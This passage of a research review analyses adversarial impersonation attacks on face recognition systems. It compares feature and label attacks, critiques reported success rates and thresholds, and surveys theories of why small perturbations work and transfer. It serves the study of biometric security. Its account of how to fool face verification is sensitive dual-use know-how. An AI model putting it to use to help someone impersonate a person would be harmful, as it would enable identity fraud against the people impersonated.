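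Twelve adversaries, each represented by one photo, then tried to impersonate everybody in the dataset. Six were celebrities from the dataset, with 2,621 possible victims each, and six were outsiders, with 2,622 each, for a total of 31,458 attempts in each of four experiments. The researchers stopped every attempt at its first success and scored how similar the altered photo looked to the original, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity scores below are averages for the six outsiders.

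| What the attack imitates | System attacked | Success | Similarity to the original photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's label | Classifier | 98.4% | 0.983 |
| The victim's template | Classifier | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| The victim's template | Euclidean distance | 100% | 0.990 |
| The victim's template | Cosine distance | 100% | 0.992 |

The first two rows compare the objectives on the same system, and the results hardly differ. Imitating the template succeeded very slightly less often, but its changes were less visible for ten of the twelve adversaries. Results differed more between systems. On the classifier, each adversary failed against 41 to 45 victims, who were mostly the same people for every adversary. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising those people even in ordinary photos. On the distance-based systems, the attacks could succeed against every victim.

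Rozsa and colleagues concluded that systems that compare embeddings are easier to attack. That is true of these systems, but it depends on the threshold. At a false accept rate of one in a thousand, an average stranger would match about 2.6 of the 2,622 templates without any attack, while the classifier gives each photo exactly one label. By that rough measure, the systems that compare embeddings were already more than twice as permissive as the classifier, and a stricter threshold would make them harder to fool. The researchers expected LOTS to work at stricter thresholds too, but did not know whether the changes would still be hard to see.

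The cosine system recognised people more accurately than the Euclidean one but was slightly easier to attack, probably because these embeddings were not scaled to unit length. To get within a Euclidean threshold, the attacker has to imitate both the length and the direction of the victim's template, while cosine distance ignores length. Two systems built on one network are weak evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and security.

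How much a photo had to change also depended on the adversary's own face. Photos of the actor Hugh Laurie, whose face the researchers call very characteristic, needed some of the most visible changes. Two of the outsiders could impersonate almost anyone with very little change to their photos. Being in the training data gave no clear advantage or disadvantage.

Rozsa and colleagues did not test the photos from the label attack on the distance-based systems, so their experiments do not show whether a photo classified as the victim would also match the victim's template.

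### Does a photo with the victim's label also match the victim?

Massoli and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on a newer network, using photos of 500 people. For the label attack, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the 500-output layer they had added to the network. For the feature attack, they used Sabour and colleagues' method to move each photo's embedding towards the victim's average embedding, stopping as soon as it was closer to the victim's average than to anyone else's. When each pixel value could change by at most 5 brightness levels, the feature attack succeeded for 95.6% of photos.

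They then used the altered photos in one-to-one verification, with the threshold at the equal error rate, a cosine similarity of 0.448 (an angle of about 63 degrees). The system compared a photo of the victim with the attacker's original photo and then with the altered one, and the table shows how many pairs it accepted as the same person in each case. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the victim in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong identity counts as a success, and the "victim" is whoever the system mistakes the attacker for.

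| Attack | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Features, targeted | 4.0% | 92.8% |
| Label, targeted | 50.5% | 34.9% |
| Features, untargeted | 19.9% | 81.5% |
| Label, untargeted | 8.0% | 9.3% |

The second column is the obvious problem, because every row should start with pairs of different people, and at this threshold the system should accept about 4% of such pairs. The first row fits, but the untargeted rows start higher because an untargeted attack tends to end at somebody who already resembles the attacker, and the researchers chose the pairs by where the attack ended. This selection effect should be strongest for the feature attack, which counts as successful when another person's average embedding becomes the nearest.

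That explanation doesn't apply to the 50.5%, because the victim in a targeted attack is chosen beforehand. A random sample of strangers could not produce that figure at this threshold. Either the sample contained many lookalikes, or something went wrong when the researchers assembled the pairs. Massoli, Carrara and Amato (2021) repeated the figures in the journal version of the paper, again without an explanation.

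This makes comparing the changes from before to after meaningless, because the feature attack had 96% of pairs left to match and the label attack only half. The "after" figures are more informative, at least if the label attack's pairs really were lookalikes. Starting with more matches should have helped the label attack, but it still finished 58 points behind. Its fall from 50.5% to 34.9% is strange, though. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces the victim's label, so it should not lose nearly a third of the matches the attacker already had. Massoli and colleagues call the attack's behaviour in this test unpredictable. The untargeted results are safer evidence, and they also favour the feature attack, which gained about 62 percentage points while the label attack gained about one.

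The researchers also checked whether the altered photos still matched other photos of the attacker. Before the attacks, the system rejected close to 4% of such pairs in every case. The two attacks' results were much closer on this test, with 18.9% of pairs rejected after the targeted feature attack and 17.1% after the label attack. Neither attack was designed to avoid recognition, so the increase was only a side effect.

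Under the feature attack, the system accepted 92.8% of pairs with the victim and still accepted 81.1% of pairs with the attacker, so most of the altered photos must have matched both people. The lenient 63-degree threshold makes this possible. If two people's embeddings are at right angles, a photo halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, well within the threshold. The feature attack could therefore stop about halfway and still produce a match.

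The label attack's photos also mostly matched the attacker, but far fewer of them matched the victim. Their label had changed, but their features had not moved far enough toward the victim's. This can happen because the classifier's boundary depends on its learned weights, and training doesn't require the boundary to lie halfway between two people's photos.

A follow-up paper, *kNN-guided Adversarial Attacks* (Massoli, Falchi and Amato, 2020), compared the feature attack with two iterated gradient sign attacks on the label. It measured how far each altered photo ended up from the victim's average embedding. Using a threshold on that distance, 97.3% of the targeted feature attacks succeeded, against 2.7% and 4.5% of the label attacks. The paper describes this threshold as hypothetical, and moving it would change all the percentages, but the two groups of photos were clearly far apart. The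 paper does not report whether the label attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from stopping early.

### When the attacker does not know which photo is enrolled

*Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest gap in a test with a properly measured threshold. Its attack, SGADV, reduces the distance between the embeddings of the altered photo and a photo of the victim until the distance stops falling or the attack has taken 1,000 steps. It can change each pixel value by at most 3% of the brightness range, or just under 8 levels.

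The researchers altered 1,580 photos, ten each of 158 people, to impersonate 158 people from a different dataset. In the white-box test, the system had enrolled the same photo of the victim that the attacker used. In the grey-box test, it had enrolled another photo of the victim, and the researchers tried each altered photo against the victim's nine other photos. They attacked two networks, FaceNet and InsightFace, with thresholds set at the equal error rate.

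They compared SGADV with four attacks that they describe as label-based: the Carlini-Wagner attack, the fast gradient sign method, PGD (the iterated sign method with a random starting point) and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the shortest route across the decision boundary. In the white-box test, every attack succeeded every time except the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one step and succeeded in 53% of cases on FaceNet and 73% on InsightFace. The table gives the grey-box results and the average final distance from the photo that the attacker used.

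| Attack | FaceNet: final distance | FaceNet: grey-box success | InsightFace: final distance | InsightFace: grey-box success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.2965 | 10.72% | 0.4144 | 10.58% |
| DeepFool | 0.2942 | 11.72% | 0.4128 | 11.19% |
| PGD | 0.2834 | 17.28% | 0.4056 | 15.15% |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.2922 | 22.71% | 0.3844 | 29.11% |
| SGADV | 0.0032 | 98.74% | 0.0665 | 93.23% |

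The threshold was 0.2967 for FaceNet and 0.4146 for InsightFace, measured as half the cosine distance, $d=(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The FaceNet threshold corresponds to an angle of 66 degrees. The Carlini-Wagner attack ended almost exactly at that threshold, while SGADV ended about 6 degrees from the victim's photo.

An image just inside the threshold of one photo can easily be outside the threshold of the next, and the final distances explain most of the results. On InsightFace, the attacks rank in the same order by final distance as by success. The same is true on FaceNet, except for the fast gradient sign method. Its final distances vary widely around their average, since its single step leaves some photos well inside the threshold and about half outside.

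SGADV altered the photos more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did. On a standard measure of image similarity, where 1 means identical, SGADV's photos scored 0.855 in attacks on FaceNet, compared with 0.999 for Carlini-Wagner. Wang and colleagues judge the changes negligible to the eye in both cases.

### How often should a barely successful attack work on another photo?

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical estimate. The label-based attack stops once the altered photo is within $T$ of the photo that the attacker holds. The enrolled photo is normally within $T$ of that photo too, since both show the same person. They conclude that the altered photo and the enrolled one are at most $2T$ apart. If every distance from 0 to $2T$ is equally likely, half of the attacks succeed. SGADV ends at a much smaller distance $\ell$ from the attacker's photo, so the same reasoning gives a success rate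 of

$$\frac{T}{T+\ell}.$$

The formula gives 98.9% for FaceNet, very close to the observed 98.74%. Its other predictions fit badly. For SGADV on InsightFace it predicts 86%, but the observed rate was 93%. The three label-based attacks that always reached the threshold succeeded in 11% to 17% of cases, far below the predicted half.

One error is in the bound. Angles on a sphere obey the rule that two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third, but this distance does not. If $\tau$ is the threshold angle, the altered photo and the enrolled photo can be up to $2\tau$ apart, and the corresponding distance is

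$$\sin^2\tau = 4T(1-T).$$

For FaceNet, the corrected limit is 0.83 instead of 0.59. If all distances up to that limit were equally likely, 36% of the attacks would succeed, which is still at least twice the observed rate for those three attacks. So the assumption of equal likelihood must also be wrong.

A better model uses the fact that unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to right angles. The altered photo differs from the attacker's photo of the victim in one direction, because it started as somebody else's face. The enrolled photo differs from it in another direction, because of things like pose and lighting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-task Adversarial Attack Against Face Authentication*, switched to a right-angled triangle of this kind when they analysed a successor to SGADV. They used the ordinary Pythagorean formula, which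 is not exact for this measure of distance. On a sphere, the cosines of the two shorter sides multiply. If $e$ is the distance between the two photos of the victim, the distance from the altered photo to the enrolled one is

$$D = \ell + e - 2\ell e,$$

and the attack succeeds when

$$e \le \frac{T-\ell}{1-2\ell}.$$

At SGADV's average final distance on FaceNet, the enrolled photo can be up to 0.295 from the attacker's photo of the victim, almost the full threshold, and still match the altered photo. The altered photo should therefore match nearly every photo that the victim's own photo would match. This explains why SGADV fails about as often as the system rejects the genuine user. Wang and colleagues noticed that SGADV's success rate and the system's equal error rate add up to almost exactly 100%, at 99.94% for FaceNet and 99.46% for InsightFace.

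With PGD's average distance, the limit on $e$ falls to 0.031, an angle of 20 degrees. For the Carlini-Wagner attack it is 0.0005, or less than 3 degrees, and few pairs of photos of one person are that similar. Under the model, the Carlini-Wagner attack should therefore almost never work on another photo, yet the reported rate is about 11%. Real embeddings will not fit the right-angle assumption perfectly. The count may also have included the photo the attacker used, which alone would add ten percentage points. The researchers write that they tested only the other nine photos, but their formula for the success rate averages over all of the victim's photos.

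### The label-based attacks were feature attacks that stopped early

A more serious problem with the comparison is the loss that the label-based attacks used. A verification system has no class for the victim, so Wang and colleagues treated "accept" and "reject" as the two labels. They then needed a probability of acceptance, and they calculated it from the distance $d$ between the embeddings. The resulting loss is

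$$J = \begin{cases} -\log\dfrac{1-d}{1-T} & \text{if } d > T,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } d \le T.\end{cases}$$

Outside the threshold, the gradient of this loss is the gradient of $d$, divided by $1-d$. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, which the division does not change because $1-d$ is positive. From the same starting point, PGD would therefore take exactly the same steps with this loss as SGADV does, until the photo reaches the threshold. The loss is then flat and its gradient is zero, so the photo stops changing. PGD had a limit of 40 steps and SGADV had 1,000, but extra steps would not have moved PGD's photo any further inside the threshold.

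So PGD in this experiment was a feature-space attack that stopped at the threshold. The gap between 17.28% and 98.74% measures how much an attack gains by continuing after its first success, not whether class labels are a worse target than embeddings. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack used the same loss and are designed to find small changes, so they were even less likely to continue past the threshold.

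The 2024 paper supports this reading by testing different numbers of steps. PGD's distance levelled off just after it passed the threshold. The newer attack's distance kept falling, and its grey-box success rose as it fell. Extra steps after the threshold made no difference in the white-box test, where any match is enough. Wang and colleagues also repeated the main comparison on CurricularFace, a 2020 network. SGADV succeeded in 94.86% of grey-box cases and the label-based attacks in 10.75% to 22.59%. The label-based attacks again stopped at the threshold.

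### What the objective contributes

A fair test would give the label attack a real class for the victim and let it continue until the classifier was very confident. Both attacks would use the same budget and number of steps, and both sets of altered photos would then be tested against other pictures of the victim. Neither Rozsa and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran that test, and the follow-up by Massoli and colleagues does not give enough detail to tell whether it qualifies.

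Either kind of attack could work better. A classifier trained with a margin loss such as ArcFace has a weight vector for each person, near the centre of the embeddings of that person's photos. A label-space attack that got close to the victim's vector might match more of the victim's photos than a feature-space attack aimed at a single photo. But a label loss also rewards moving away from everybody else, which can push the embedding past the victim's.

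The experiment by Massoli and colleagues is still the best evidence that the objective itself makes a difference, despite its unexplained starting point. Their feature attack stopped as soon as the victim's average embedding became the nearest, yet it produced far more matches than the label attack. Early stopping gave poor results in the SGADV experiment, but there PGD aimed at a single photo and stopped at the very edge of the threshold. The feature attack by Massoli and colleagues aimed at an average over many photos and stopped halfway to the victim, which was comfortably inside the lenient threshold they used.

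### Newer networks and stricter thresholds

Recent studies tend to use an embedding loss without comparing it with a label-based one. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) attacks seven face recognition models, including one built on a Swin Transformer and others trained with ArcFace and a related loss, MagFace. To dodge recognition, it uses an image generator to change attributes such as age or pose, and its loss is the similarity between the edited face and an enrolled photo of the same person. The study shows that researchers still use embedding losses on newer architectures, but it has no label-based version of the attack, so it does not replicate any of the three comparisons.

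The thresholds in those comparisons are another reason for caution. At the threshold the SGADV experiment used for InsightFace, the system accepted one stranger in sixteen without any attack. *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier studies of impersonation used a false match rate of around one in a thousand, while the target for high-security systems is one in a million.

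A stricter threshold should hurt a label attack more, because a photo altered just enough to get the victim's label is then more likely to fall short of a match. It would also force a feature attack to move the embedding further. But if the feature attack can still get as close as SGADV did on FaceNet, a stricter threshold offers little protection, because the altered photo would be accepted nearly as often as a genuine photo of the victim, and a threshold strict enough to reject it would reject the victim too. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they varied the threshold on their three networks.

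## Why can a small change to an image move its embedding so far?

In the SGADV experiment on FaceNet, changing each pixel value by less than 8 brightness levels brought a stranger's embedding to about 6 degrees from the victim's. Some reasons for this apply to neural networks in general, and researchers still disagree about them. Others come from the way biometric systems use embeddings.

### Many tiny changes that add up

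The simplest explanation is that a network adds up its inputs, and an image has a lot of inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed it together with the fast gradient sign method. Suppose that one output of the network responds linearly to the $d$ pixel values of the image:

$$r(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i.$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes this output by $\sum w_i\delta_i$. The fast gradient sign method sets every entry of $\delta$ to the maximum allowed size $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, so every term is positive and the output rises by $\varepsilon\sum|w_i|$. If a coin flip decides each sign instead, the terms largely cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) change is only $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$.

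To compare the two, suppose the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average size of a weight is then $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, which gives

$$\frac{\text{aligned}}{\text{random}}\approx\frac{\varepsilon\, d\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\varepsilon\,\sigma\sqrt{d}}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

For a 112 by 112 colour image, $d$ is 37,632, and the aligned perturbation moves the output about 155 times as far as the other, although both change every pixel value by the same amount. This ratio doubles if the image's width and height both double.

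The Gaussian assumption is only for convenience, since the ratio is $\sum|w_i|/\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$ for any set of weights. It ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to $\sqrt{d}$, or 194, when all the weights have the same size. So the effect is large unless the output depends on very few pixels.

An embedding has hundreds of numbers, but an impersonator only needs to move it towards the victim's embedding. The distance moved in that direction is a single number, so the calculation still applies. Random noise also moves the embedding, but in all directions. If the embedding has 512 numbers, each with its own independent weights, the aligned perturbation moves it only about 7 times as far in total as random noise does, but nearly all of that movement is towards the victim.

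Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% of them wrong after a single gradient sign step, although the step was large, at a quarter of the brightness range. A small neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in this way. Training that network on images with random noise of the same size reduced the error rate only to 86.2%, as one would expect if random noise hardly ever lines up with the weights.

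A deep network as a whole is not linear, though. Many divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear only within each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

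It does refute the strict version, but the changes can still add up if the weights mostly keep their signs from one region to the next, and in face recognition they often seem to. In their 2019 paper, Zhong and Deng altered the 13,233 photos in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set, to impersonate five people. They attacked three ArcFace networks with a single step of 10 brightness levels, using only the gradient at the original photo. Between 98.3% and 99.8% of attempts matched the victim, at a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand. Several smaller steps raised this to 100%, even with the change limited to 5 levels. A single step works less well on some other networks, succeeding only 53% of the time on FaceNet in the SGADV experiment.

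### Patterns that are predictive but fragile

The linear explanation does not explain why a network learns weights that an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) suggested that networks learn patterns that help with ordinary images but that a tiny change can reverse.

They use "feature" for any number that one can compute from an image. For a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

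$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,$$

where $\rho$ and $\gamma$ are positive. Features that meet only the first condition are useful but fragile. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so the network has no reason to prefer robust features over fragile ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that looked mislabelled. They used a standard network to perturb each training image slightly towards another class, then relabelled it as that class. A photo of a dog still looked like a dog but now had the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos.

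| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns from the visible content will call real dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new network could do well only by learning from the perturbations, so these must have contained patterns that also occur in real photos of cats.

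This experiment is the best evidence for separating the two explanations. A second network trained on adversarial perturbations learned something about real images, which should not have happened if the perturbations exploited only the accidental weights of one network. The explanations are still compatible, because adding up many small changes explains how a faint perturbation can have a large effect, while fragile patterns explain why the perturbation carries information that other networks can use.

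Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is closer to biometrics because it uses what is in effect a feature-space attack. They started from an unrelated image and changed it until its features, in the layer before the class scores, matched those of a chosen training image. When the features came from an ordinary network, the result still looked more like the unrelated image. Networks trained on these images, each given the label of its chosen training image, classified ordinary test photos well but had almost no resistance to attack. When the features came from a network trained to resist attacks, ordinary training on the new images produced a fairly resistant network. So vulnerability depends partly on which patterns the training images contain.

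Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a new network can't learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights, and distinguishes them from examples that use fragile patterns.

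Researchers also disagree about what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful beyond the original task, since useful features should let a network learn good general representations. This matters for face recognition because the embedding has to work for new people. However, all these experiments used ordinary image classifiers, so it is a conjecture that face embeddings rely on fragile patterns in the same way.

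### Crowded layers and large target regions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism. They propose that a major cause, or even the main one, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and activation $a_i$, and $h$ is the output of the layer, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

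$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum is interference from all the other features. An ordinary image activates few features at once, so this interference is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, in a combination that no natural image produces.

The linear argument applies inside the network as well as at the pixels. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions holds 10,000 features in random directions. Two features overlap by only about 0.035 on average, so fully activating one hardly affects the reading of another. But if an attacker could shift every other feature by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the reading of feature $j$, that reading would rise by about 3.5, compared with 1 from fully activating feature $j$ itself.

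In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on small networks in which they could control the overlap between features. They calculated from the features' directions which perturbation should work best, then compared it with the one a standard gradient attack found. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, against roughly zero for random perturbations. Attacks on image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer also had the structure the theory predicts. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and that their explanation complements the others.

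Face networks would be an obvious place to test this. A face network that learns the 10,575 identities in CASIA-WebFace with a 512-number embedding has one dimension for about every twenty identities, while the narrowest layer in those image classifiers had one for every five classes.

One geometric explanation is that the set of images an attacker can aim for is very large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) took the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class and estimated how many independent directions it extends in. For small images with 3,072 pixel values, a standard network's set extended in about 3,060 directions, while real photos of one class varied in only about 10. A set that extends in almost every direction fills much of the space of possible images, so any image is likely to be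 close to it.

They found the same in CLIP, a model that embeds pictures and text in a shared space. They defined the set as all images whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 to the embedding of a phrase. Face recognition systems use the same kind of rule to declare a match. The set extended along more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions and was just as large for a phrase of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 classifiers, those that resisted attacks better had smaller sets that lay farther from random images.

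That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sampling method itself produces part of the link between a set's size and its distance. To sample a set, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction and so makes the set look large. They also did not test face recognition, so it is a conjecture that the images matching a given person's template come close to every other face photo.

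### What biometric systems add

The distance between embeddings changes smoothly as the image changes, so an attacker always has a gradient to follow. Zhong and Deng's single-step attack on embeddings almost always worked. They left single-step attacks on a chosen label out of their results because these often failed on face networks. The comparison favours the embedding attack because it only had to get within the threshold, while the label attack had to hit one exact identity out of at least 9,000.

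Face recognition also has to work for people who were not in the training data. Experiments have clearly shown that attacks succeed in this open-set situation. Xie and colleagues, for example, trained on CASIA-WebFace and attacked photos of different people from LFW. New people may also be easier to attack, because training directly separates only the people in the training set, but this is a conjecture. None of the experiments described so far compares victims from inside and outside the training set on the same network.

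An attacker needs a photo of the victim, and photos of famous people are easy to find. VGGFace2, a public training set, has about 360 photos for each of its 9,131 celebrities. The SGADV experiment showed that a single photo can be enough, even when the system has enrolled a different one. Rozsa and colleagues proposed averaging several photos from the internet but did not test this, and used the system's own templates as targets. These studies also did not test how well ordinary people's public photos would work.

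Many recognition systems may build on similar public networks, which would let an attacker develop an attack on a close copy of the target. Zhong and Deng describe ArcFace as widely accepted by industry, but they don't report how many deployed products use it or a similar model, so this cause is a conjecture. Its importance depends on how similar different models' embeddings are.

Finally, a system that searches a large gallery gives the attacker many possible victims. With a million templates of other people, and a false match probability of one in a million for each independent comparison, the chance of at least one false match is

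$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-\frac{1}{e}\approx 63\%.$$

Someone who does not care whom they impersonate has a 63% chance of matching somebody in the gallery with an unaltered photo. If the photo does not match, its embedding is probably not far outside the threshold of the nearest template. The operator would need a false match probability of about one in 100 million per comparison to reduce the chance of a match with an unaltered photo to 1%. The gallery's size does not help an attacker who wants to impersonate one particular person.

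### Natural-looking edits

In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of gallery size using small changes to facial attributes rather than direct changes to pixels. They used StyleGAN, an image generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic face. Earlier research had found how to shift these numbers to change a face's pose, age, gender, smile or glasses. They chose a limit for each attribute by eye, so that the edited face arguably still showed the same person. Their attack searched within those limits for a version that the network would match with somebody else.

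The gallery held 100,000 generated people, and the attack targeted 5,000 of them. It fooled a public ArcFace model for 15.1% of them, and two FaceNet models for 23.1% and 29.0%. When the researchers increased the gallery from 5,000 people to a million, the share of faces that the models still recognised under attack fell from around 85% to around 70%, so the attack's success rate roughly doubled. The system always picked the closest person and did not apply a threshold, so these figures do not apply directly to a watchlist search.

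On all three models, the attack used the largest share of its budget on glasses. Changes to smile and gender were among the least useful. People also find it harder to recognise someone who has put on or taken off glasses, so this weakness is more like human error than a reaction to invisible noise is.

A likely reason for these results is that the embeddings depend on glasses and pose more than they should. That would also explain why these attacks succeeded much less often than attacks on pixels. Adding up many tiny changes can't explain the results, because the attacker controls only five numbers. For a linear response, the best direction in five dimensions is only about 2.2 times as effective as a typical random one of the same length.

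### Are some people easier to impersonate?

A 1998 study of speaker recognition by George Doddington and colleagues gave biometrics researchers names for people who cause unusual numbers of errors. "Goats" are hard to recognise, "lambs" are easy to imitate, and "wolves" easily pass as others. Rozsa and colleagues used the term "wolves" for the actors Halle Berry and Ewan McGregor, whose photos needed the least change to impersonate other people. On the system that used cosine distance, McGregor's altered photos had an average similarity of 0.9957 to the original, compared with 0.9891 for Naomi Watts. Watts's photos had to change about two and a half times as much, measured by how far the similarity fell below 1.

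Rozsa and colleagues believe that a face close to the average starts closer to other people's faces than a very distinctive one does. They did not measure how average each face was, so this is a conjecture. They also used only one photo of each of the twelve attackers, and a different photo of Naomi Watts might have done better. Showing that the person matters, and not just the pose or lighting, would require many photos of each attacker.

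There is even less evidence about lambs. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the people their attackers failed to impersonate on the classifier are goats, but on the systems that compare embeddings, attackers could impersonate every victim. Similarity between attacker and victim also seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues treated handwritten digits as people, turning a 4 into a 9 or a 3 into a 5 took much smaller changes than most other pairs did.

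### How small can the change be?

Xie and colleagues turned the smallest successful change into a measure of robustness. For two people with $n_1$ and $n_2$ photos, they define

$$\mathcal{H}_{1,2}(f)=\frac{1}{n_1n_2}\sum_{x_1}\sum_{x_2}\ \inf_{D(f(\tilde{x}_1),\,f(x_2))\le T}\ \|\tilde{x}_1-x_1\|_2.$$

For each pair of photos, $\mathcal{H}$ measures the smallest change to the first person's photo that makes it match the second person's. The robustness index is the average of $\mathcal{H}$ over all pairs of people, so a higher value means a more robust network. On LFW, the index was 0.572 for SphereFace and 0.612 for a network trained with center loss, which pulls each person's embeddings towards a common centre. Both networks were fairly accurate, with equal error rates of about 2%.

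Xie and colleagues do not give the scale of the pixel values. It is almost certainly not the usual 0 to 255, because the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store, one level in one value, would have a norm of 1, which is more than 0.572. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the image has 37,632 values, then 0.572 corresponds to a typical change of about three quarters of a brightness level per value. They do not give the threshold $T$ either, and a stricter threshold would raise the index. Both networks were easy to attack by this measure, which Xie and colleagues used as a baseline for their own defence. The figures do not establish which training method is more robust, because the gap between the two networks is only 7% and SphereFace had the higher value on handwritten digits.

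Another limitation is that the measured index is only an upper bound on the true one, as with any measurement made with an attack. The formula uses the smallest possible change, but the researchers estimated that change with their modified Carlini-Wagner attack. If the attack finds a successful change of size 0.6, the minimum is at most 0.6, but a better attack might find one of size 0.3. A network can therefore get a high score simply because its gradients are hard for that attack to follow.

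The study by Pérez and colleagues shows how loose such a bound can be. Besides the attack described above, they ran FAB, which tries to find the smallest edit that fools the network. FAB found a successful edit for all 5,000 faces, but on ArcFace only 3 were within the limits the researchers had set, while the other attack found edits within those limits for about 750 faces. FAB's "minimum" was therefore too large for hundreds of faces. One likely reason is that FAB targeted only ten possible victims per face, while the other attack could produce a match with anyone in the gallery.

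Proving that no smaller change exists requires a different method. Pérez and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over many random edits and can guarantee that the averaged result stays the same within a certain distance. The guarantees covered few faces across the full range of allowed edits. The researchers concluded that stronger attacks would fool the models, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that an attack exists, and the guarantees apply to the averaged model, not the original. It is still unknown how many more faces a better attack could alter to fool the original models within the same limits.

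## Do adversarial faces made on one model fool other models?

Companies that sell face recognition rarely publish their networks, so an attacker may have to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers. If it does, the company sees only one ordinary-looking request, whereas attacks guided by the system's replies usually need many.

Adversarial faces made on one model often fool others. In 2020, researchers altered a set of faces without any access to the four commercial services they were targeting, and the services' accuracy fell from 97–99% to 69–74%. But success rates range from about 1% to almost 100%, depending on the model used to make the faces, the model being attacked and the attack method.

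### Why a perturbation can carry over

Suppose the attacker wants to raise the similarity that the hidden target computes between the altered photo and the victim's. Let $g_T$ be the gradient of that similarity on the target, and $g_S$ the gradient on the surrogate. The attacker knows only $g_S$ and takes one gradient sign step with it. To a first approximation, the target's similarity changes by

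$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_{T,i}\,\text{sign}(g_{S,i})=(2q-1)\,\varepsilon\sum_i|g_{T,i}|.$$

Here $q$ is the share of pixel values for which the two gradients have the same sign, with each value weighted by the size of the target's gradient. The step works as well as a white-box attack when $q$ is 1 and has no effect when $q$ is 0.5, because the surrogate then predicts the target's signs no better than chance.

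If $q$ is 0.55, the step has a tenth of its white-box effect. Under the Gaussian assumption used earlier, a white-box step on a 112 by 112 image moves a linear output about 155 times as far as random noise does. The transferred step is therefore still about 15 times as effective as noise, even though the two networks agree only slightly more often than chance.

Different face recognition models are likely to respond similarly to an adversarial face because developers train them for the same task, often on photos of the same celebrities. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with relabelled images also showed that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that a second network can learn and use to classify real photos.

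Feature attacks, which target embeddings, transfer better than label attacks. Zhong and Deng suggest this is partly because networks trained on different people have different lists of classes, but all use embeddings to separate faces.

Related evidence comes from face-swapping software. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2025), Lyu, Zhao and colleagues tried to alter photos so that this software could no longer copy the person's identity. Perturbations computed on one face-swapping model worked poorly on others. Perturbations computed on eight ArcFace recognition networks worked better, because face-swapping software contains a module that extracts identity, and recognition networks differ from each other less than whole face-swapping systems do.

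### Labels and features on hidden models

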